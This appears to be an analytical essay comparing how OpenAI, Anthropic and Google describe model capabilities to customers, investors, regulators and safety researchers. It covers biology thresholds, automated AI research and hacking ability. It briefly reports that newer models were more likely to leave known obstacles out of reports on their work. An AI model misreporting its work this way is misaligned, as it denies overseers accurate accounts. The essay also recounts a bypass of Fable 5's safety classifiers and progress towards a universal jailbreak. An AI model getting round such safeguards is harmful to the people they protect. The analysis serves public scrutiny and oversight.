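Some of the test conditions do favour the new model. In a footnote, OpenAI says the scores in its announcement are "the maximum at any effort", meaning it chose the best result from several settings for how long the model thinks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. OpenAI used its own software to run Astra and changed two settings to match real use more closely. The footnote describing these changes is attached only to Astra's score, so part of the gap may come from the settings.

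The documents differ more on biology. In the announcement, OpenAI calls Astra a "major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health", and its score on one test of scientific computing did rise from 22.4% to 64.6%. But the gains over the previous model in biology and chemistry were small, from 59.9% to 60.3% on one test and from 47.4% to 49.3% on another. The Critical tests in the card mostly show the same lack of progress. On the virus shell test, for example, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor 0.529. In the announcement, OpenAI discusses the Critical rating in cybersecurity but leaves out that it treats Astra as High in biology. A customer would have to open the card to learn this, though OpenAI published the card on the same day and linked to it.

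OpenAI also announced that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where its predecessor did so 48% of the time. Six days later, the company added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announces Astra's successor, promises "a new standard for professional work". In the overview of the new models' card, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI says they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which might matter to a business as much as to a safety researcher.

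The evidence on Anthropic also doesn't support a simple division between a best-case announcement and a cautious card. Anthropic reported in the card which effort setting worked best in the business simulation, and later corrected it from "max" to "high". The announcement included a biological claim that outsiders couldn't yet check. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. The company said it intended to publish the results in the coming months.

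Anthropic's two product names make comparison harder. The company's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. A Mythos score therefore describes the abilities of both.

Google uses promotional wording in both kinds of document. It described both Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its April 2025 card, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its February 2026 card, as "Google's most advanced model for complex tasks". The phrase is a template, so readers can't learn from it what either model can do.

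### Biology thresholds and a trial with novices

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one covers help with existing weapons, and the higher one covers help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

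OpenAI and Anthropic therefore put their leading models in roughly the same place in autumn 2026, above the lower threshold and below the higher one. Their agreement is reassuring but not fully independent evidence, because both companies have to rely on indirect tests and both would need stronger safeguards if they decided that a model had crossed the higher threshold.

A better test of the lower threshold is to give novices an AI model and see what they can do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people. Some had help from AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without finished a core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

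So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

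The trial suggests that the models available in mid-2025 were less dangerous in practice than their scores on written tests implied. Some of those models could match experts at answering questions about laboratory problems, but they didn't clearly help beginners do the work. The trial is much weaker evidence about Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which are more than a year newer. A similar trial with current models would be better evidence about the lower threshold than another set of multiple-choice questions.

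### Declaring a threshold reached without proof

Companies had reasons to declare the lower threshold reached before anyone had trial results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated the product as High in biology, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Hong and colleagues ran their trial that summer.

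In both cases, the company decided that the evidence was no longer good enough to justify going without safeguards. That is a much weaker claim than saying the model can help someone build a weapon. An investor who reads "High capability" as a measured achievement will overestimate the model, and so will a lawmaker who reads it as a proven danger. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might still change its conclusion about Astra.

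This kind of caution also becomes easier once a company has built safeguards for one High model, because it can treat the next one as High with little extra work and avoid a difficult argument about the evidence. Crossing a higher threshold is more burdensome, so a sceptic might expect companies to be cautious about the lower threshold but to demand stronger evidence for the higher one. OpenAI's biology decisions fit that pattern, but its cybersecurity decision doesn't, because it declared Astra Critical in that area and had to pause internal work that didn't meet the new safeguards.

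## Automated AI research as described to each audience

An AI model that can do AI research makes a company more valuable because it helps the company build its next model sooner. Safety frameworks treat the same ability as a danger. If each model designed and trained its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, AI might improve faster than anyone could check or control. A company therefore has reason to emphasize the ability to investors and downplay it to regulators.

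OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed figures on automated AI research, but they use several measures: the amount of code AI writes, the number of tasks it completes, comparisons with a human worker such as an intern, and estimates of how much faster new models are improving.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that he said this on the day OpenAI finished becoming a public benefit corporation, which made it easier for the company to raise money. The timing suited a pitch to investors, but a restructuring is also an obvious time for a company to set out its plans.

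On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help a person may give. The same document reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

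In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) used a stricter measure, which counted only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The "intern" that OpenAI had announced a month earlier therefore could not be relied on to do a day's work alone. But OpenAI had included "under human direction" in its definition, so the two reports differ in emphasis and don't contradict each other.

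The rise since March may also overstate how much the models improved, because researchers changed which tasks they delegated. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. At those rates, a team that delegated equal numbers of both would see its agents succeed 52% of the time. If the team learned to make four fifths of its delegated tasks monitoring jobs, the rate would rise to 68% with the same model. The choice of task also affects how results are described to the public. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) turned the weak result on serving code into a headline about agents that "stumble on core software engineering".

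OpenAI's staff gave a similarly mixed account. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

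### The threshold that OpenAI's announcement left out

OpenAI sets its own thresholds for this ability in the April 2025 version of its safety framework. A model is High in self-improvement if it is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

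OpenAI's definition of an intern includes jobs that take a skilled researcher several days, so a system that did those reliably would be hard to tell from a mid-career engineer, even though "intern" sounds more junior. In the September report, OpenAI mentions its framework only in connection with Astra's hacking ability, so readers learn that OpenAI has met a goal for automating research, but not how close this brings it to its own threshold for the same ability. This omission matters because crossing a threshold has consequences. When early evidence suggested in August that Astra might be Critical in hacking, OpenAI restricted it to more secure systems. The computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, although other models took up most of the difference.

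Two OpenAI documents from February 2026 come closer to a matched comparison because both describe the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI announced that the model had been "instrumental in creating itself", as Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* recounts. Staff had used it to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test failures. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the model did not reach High in self-improvement. Both statements can be true, because a model can help with debugging without doing the work of a mid-career engineer. But customers who read only the announcement probably had a higher opinion of the model than readers of the card did.

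OpenAI has not played down automated AI research when addressing governments. In June 2026 it warned that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement and that institutions were not ready, though *OpenAI Signals Recursive Self-Improvement Is Emerging Now* (gentic.news) points out that it provided no evidence. In its September report, OpenAI provided some evidence and repeated a recommendation from its policy blueprint that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for mandatory safety rules at the same time.

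| Audience and date | OpenAI's claim | Definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" | Help with debugging, deployment and tests | Examples from its development |
| Safety researchers, February 2026 | The same model is not High in self-improvement | Equivalent to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's judgement in the system card |
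| Governments, June 2026 | Early signs of recursive self-improvement | AI speeding up AI development | None |
| General public, September 2026 | The "research intern" goal is met | Well-defined tasks under human direction, some lasting days | Usage data and success rates, including tasks where people helped |
| General public, November 2026 | Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Finished without intervention | Estimates from real delegated work |

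The table has no row for investors because OpenAI's offering documents are still private. When they are published, they will show whether OpenAI calls its system an intern to investors, gives them the 46% figure, or uses vaguer language than either.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a long essay on automated AI research, in June 2026, the same week it confidentially submitted its draft registration statement. The essay reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as having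 no AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

The reported share of code written by AI also depends on who is speaking. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said AI wrote 100% of his code, while a company spokesperson put the share across Anthropic at 70% to 90%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more. According to a footnote in the June essay, their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. The figures differ in definition and emphasis, and the higher one is not false, but someone who hears it in an interview won't see the footnote explaining what it includes.

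None of these figures measures research. In February, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that none of the 16 staff members it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Only weeks earlier, the spokesperson had said that Claude wrote most of the company's code. The two statements are compatible, because software engineers can have Claude write the code and still decide what to build.

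Anthropic is fairly open in the essay about what Claude lacks, writing that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals. It also tested models on 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the person's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic put the first result in a chart and the second in a footnote, so readers who saw only the chart might have thought Claude already had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

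News coverage made the essay sound more drastic than it was. Fortune (2026) described it as urging an industry-wide pause and noted that the warning came as Anthropic prepared to go public. Anthropic had written that the world should have the *option* to slow or pause, and that it would expect to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's notice of its confidential filing contained no description of its models, because of the publicity rules. The SEC normally makes companies release confidential drafts at least 15 days before they market the shares, so researchers should now be able to compare what Anthropic drafted for investors in June with what it published for everyone else that week.

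In September, Anthropic released a measure closer to research itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate for August was 26%, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was. Using Claude as the judge is a weakness because it may overrate or underrate its own contribution.

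In the summer of 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have said that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's production code, that it led about a quarter of the company's research and development, or that, by the same measure, it did none of that research and development with full autonomy. A company would choose the first claim to impress investors and the last to reassure a regulator.

In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. The warning is vaguer than what Anthropic had already published and leaves out the most impressive figure. Mowshowitz reads the filing as describing a company whose core plan is to build AI that improves AI. If he is right, Anthropic is presenting the same process to investors as both its strategy and one of its main risks.

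### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's clearest omission concerns its own threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers models as of July 15, the company set the threshold at AI progress twice as fast as before AI began to help, provided automation caused the increase. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's explanation that the threshold is an early warning. Anthropic most fears progress equivalent to a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing within a single year. By the time it reaches the threshold, it plans to have strengthened its security and to be keeping logs of all critical AI development, among other measures.

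In an earlier version of this assessment, in February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, partly because it neglected acceleration short of full automation. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

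In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its best tests were struggling to keep up with the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR received a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97.

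The models, the ability and the date are the same in both versions, so this is a strictly matched comparison. The public statement was not false, since Anthropic did estimate a figure below two. But it left out that the estimate was only 0.03 below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. The admission of lower confidence only partly makes up for this omission.

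Anthropic could have had a commercial motive, a safety motive or both. It told METR that its redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. An estimate of the overall pace doesn't explain how to achieve it, but in Ding's model of warnings, just learning that a competitor is ahead makes rivals speed up. Reporting a figure below two also let Anthropic avoid declaring that it had reached the threshold. The documents can't show which of these mattered.

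METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. One of them, Model 2, was somewhat more capable than the strongest model Anthropic had released. The company had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), though its staff used it heavily. Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of a set of difficult problems from Anthropic's past work. The company thought a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Model 2 clearly fell short on this second test, although the company's overall pace of progress may have reached the threshold.

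On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other developers are included.

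METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. This matters because Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by automation. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI explains 80% of the rise, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which is below the twofold threshold. At the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to double it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted AI's share of the increase, telling a general audience only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

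Three days before METR published, Anthropic amended its prospectus to warn that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. In August it had said "not yet", so this looks like a change of view, which three more months of progress could justify. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's work, so it almost certainly knew what METR would publish and had a legal reason to warn investors first.

The wording also resembles the warnings at issue in the Alphabet and Facebook cases. Anthropic told investors it might soon reach the threshold, after privately calling it plausible that it had passed the relevant pace by July. The resemblance is limited because Alphabet knew its bug had happened, while Anthropic was unsure whether it had reached the threshold. But investors would have learned more from a warning that Anthropic might already have reached it.

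| Audience and date | Anthropic's claim | Definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, June 2026 | Claude writes over 80% of code | Lines merged to production and traced to Claude | Internal code records |
| METR, August 2026 | Plausibly more than twice the earlier pace | Overall speed of AI progress | Private estimates and indicators |
| Safety researchers and public, August 2026 | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | The same | A public, redacted version of the same report |
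| General public, September 2026 | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | Does most of a task under supervision | Sampled tasks, rated by Claude |
| Investors, October 2026 | Models write a growing share of code and do some safety research | None given in the warning | Risk factors |
| Investors, November 2026 | May "imminently" reach the threshold | Set by the safety framework | Amended risk factors |

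### Why large automation can mean modest acceleration

The strongest defense of the companies is that AI can do most of the work in a laboratory without making research much faster. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 55, so research moves 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the pace would only double. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

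Anthropic and OpenAI both describe bottlenecks that remain when AI speeds up part of their work. Anthropic writes that reviewing code became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much of it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and notes that experiments also have to wait for computing power. In informal polls that METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated a twofold speedup for the company as a whole.

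Google's statements fit the same pattern, although they are older. In April 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts on an earnings call that well over 30% of the code its engineers checked in involved AI suggestions that a person had accepted. Two months later, in its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google judged the model to be below its threshold for AI research. Its framework at the time gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of what would meet the threshold. A programmer can accept many suggestions without working twice as fast, so the two statements don't conflict. Pichai's figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because code can include an accepted AI suggestion without being written by AI.

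This argument explains why "80% of code" and "below the threshold" can both be true, but not why Anthropic gave METR and the public different accounts of the same estimate, or why OpenAI announced an automated intern without relating it to the company's own threshold.

### What outside tests add

Outsiders have also tested how well models do research, and two results from autumn 2026 seem to conflict. In *TasteVal*, published in October, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, they matched the experts' best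 attempts around June, when Anthropic was describing research judgement as the advantage people still had.

In November, the research group Epoch AI (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own research. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra's work averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2's averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's use of Claude to rate Claude. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

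The tests probably measure different kinds of judgement. In *TasteVal*, the goal is fixed and the model has to choose experiments that reach it efficiently. Epoch's employees also have to decide which results matter to a reader and notice when a first answer isn't good enough. This second kind of judgement is closer to what separates OpenAI's "intern" from the "researcher" it has promised by March 2028.

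Epoch's scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because an average grade of 65% is not a completion rate and OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate. But OpenAI's own staff made much the same complaints about the agents' research judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure, and Anthropic gave the same reason for its lower confidence in August. As measurement gets harder, a company close to its threshold has more room to choose the estimate it prefers, and outsiders may have fewer tests with which to dispute it.

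## Hacking ability as described to each audience

A model that can find and exploit software flaws helps both the people who protect computer systems and the people who attack them. In April 2026 Anthropic warned the public that it had built such a model and would not sell it generally. By June it was selling a product based on a similar model and trying to convince the US government that it was safe. Because these statements came within three months of each other, they are closer to a matched comparison than most company statements.

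### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, presented Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that AI models could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company warned that the ability might soon spread to people who wouldn't use it safely, and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

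Anthropic therefore gave the model only to 11 partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to help them find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

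AWS gave customers a milder description on the same day. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presented the model as a way to speed up defensive work with "less manual guidance than previous AI models". Anthropic told the public that Mythos Preview had found nearly all of the flaws Anthropic described in detail "entirely autonomously". Early users' experience was closer to AWS's description. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that much depended on how well people directed such models and checked their results. Both accounts can be true, because a model may find a flaw on its own while people still have to decide whether it matters and how to fix it.

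Anthropic also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Those talks were private, but Anthropic argued in the announcement that the new abilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The warning thus supported both restricting this model and building stronger ones. Stock market investors had no prospectus to compare with the warning, and Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft only on June 1.

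In test results published at launch, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, according to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. It also turned 72.4% of identified flaws into working attacks, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do. After reading the system card, Mowshowitz concluded in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model's overall abilities were roughly on trend for its size and date, but that its hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary".

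### The marketing charge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" later in April in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on you and will sell you a shelter for $100 million. He suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

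Anthropic offered its partners $100 million in free usage; it did not charge them that amount, as Altman's comparison implies. They would start paying once the free usage ran out, though, and a security team that has come to rely on a model is a good sales prospect.

*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that readers should be sceptical of companies' release documents because companies publish them mainly to attract customers and investors, though not everything in them is false. It criticises Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, for repeating Anthropic's claims with little analysis of his own. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin replied to similar critics that he was "50/50" on the question.

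The best argument for Anthropic's sincerity is that it gave up sales by restricting Claude Mythos. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's reason, which was to give the industry time to prepare. But Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to serve the model to everyone anyway. It charged Glasswing members two and a half times as much per word as it later charged for Claude Fable 5, and when it released Fable 5, it rationed access on subscription plans because it was unsure of its capacity. If capacity was already short in April, Anthropic gave up fewer sales than it seems.

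### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Outsiders could test whether Anthropic's warning was accurate, whatever its motive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, separates two abilities that Anthropic had claimed together. An attacker needs both discovery, which means finding a weakness in a program, and exploit development, which means building an attack on a known weakness.

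The evidence on exploits supports Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploits than GPT-5.5, although the ranges overlap slightly.

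Critics who had thought the two models were equal were often using results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, such as CyberGym. CyberGym gives a model the description of a known flaw and asks it to make the program crash, so it measures a simple kind of exploitation, not the ability to find flaws. Epoch AI also used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts Mythos Preview's lead from about 17 percentage points to nine.

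The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" on earlier ones, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. The model completed one of these simulations in full in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that AISI could not tell from these tests whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

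The evidence on discovery is much weaker. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE says even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

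The closest thing to a controlled test came from curl, widely used software whose maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in finding flaws is that it wastes less of people's time, because it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

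So Anthropic's warning was mostly accurate, but its most memorable evidence, the thousands of flaws, concerned the ability whose improvement is hardest to show. This may have affected how officials reacted. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, as seeing "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called the model a real technical advance but thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about its use in the field.

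The flaws found later don't settle the matter either. By June, Glasswing's participants had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious, and 1,094 of those ratings had been confirmed, according to Winsome Marketing. The second figure may be lower only because nobody had yet checked the rest. Neither figure shows how many flaws the software's makers had fixed, which matters more to defenders. At launch, Anthropic reported fixes for the three flaws it used as its main examples, including the 27-year-old one.

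### Fable 5 and the government's order

On June 9, nine weeks after the warning, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had gone from treating all existing safeguards as inadequate to a public launch. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to sell such models widely once it had better safeguards, which it now said it had.

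Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing members without the hacking safeguards and claimed it had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and pass risky ones to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks.

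The company acknowledged that nobody could completely prevent a universal jailbreak, a method that switches off the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Its outside testers hadn't found one, but AISI had "made progress towards one" in a short first attempt.

Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic shut off both late that Friday. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter had given no specific reasons, and that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found the method, as the company confirmed on June 30.

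### Had Anthropic changed its account of the danger?

Anthropic's public statements moved between two subjects, the model without safeguards and the product with them. They don't show that the company exaggerated the danger in April, when fear brought attention, and then minimised it in June, when fear had led to the loss of a product.

| Date | The model without safeguards | The product with safeguards |
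|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Outdoes all but the most skilled people | Not yet possible; Anthropic still has to develop the safeguards |
| June 9 | Could cause "serious damage" | Safe enough for general release, though not perfectly protected |
| June 12 | No new claim | Risks "comparable" to those of models already in use |
| June 30 | Outdoes every other model and all but the most skilled experts | No unique offensive abilities |

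The April entry describes Mythos Preview, and the others describe its successor, which did only modestly better in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic claimed throughout that the underlying model was dangerous. In the last row, taken from *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still called Mythos 5's abilities "prodigious" on the day the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's method got past its safeguards, but said the results were harmless. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, and it said the requests Amazon got through were of this kind.

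Epoch AI's evidence on finding flaws supports that defence. If older models were already good at it, a bypass that lets someone find simple flaws adds little danger. The same evidence weakens the April announcement, in which Anthropic presented finding flaws as half of a leap in ability. The two positions are compatible because the flaws cited in April were much harder to find, but an official who remembered only the headline could reasonably have been confused.

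The June 12 statement also has two gaps. First, Anthropic wrote that no tester, including AISI, had found a universal jailbreak, but didn't mention that AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic had published that fact three days earlier, so it wasn't hiding it, but the fact was among the most relevant to a government worried about bypasses. Second, Anthropic wrote only that Amazon's method had been used to identify flaws. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It had since tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could produce the same code. Anthropic may have learned of this case only after June 12, although by that date it had already read what it believed was the report behind the order.

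The order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic defended only Fable 5. Mythos 5 had no hacking safeguards for the company to cite. Given what Anthropic had said about Mythos 5 since April, it would have struggled to argue that foreign access to the model was not the government's concern.

One of Fable 5's safeguards is evidence that Anthropic is sincere about the danger of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic keeps all customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and in June it said the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the same problem in its prospectus and thinks it contributed to a weak third quarter. Investors and safety audiences therefore got the same account, and a company that saw the danger only as good advertising would have had little reason to keep the policy.

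### How the dispute ended

On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but warned that it would also interrupt harmless programming work more often. Anthropic said testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

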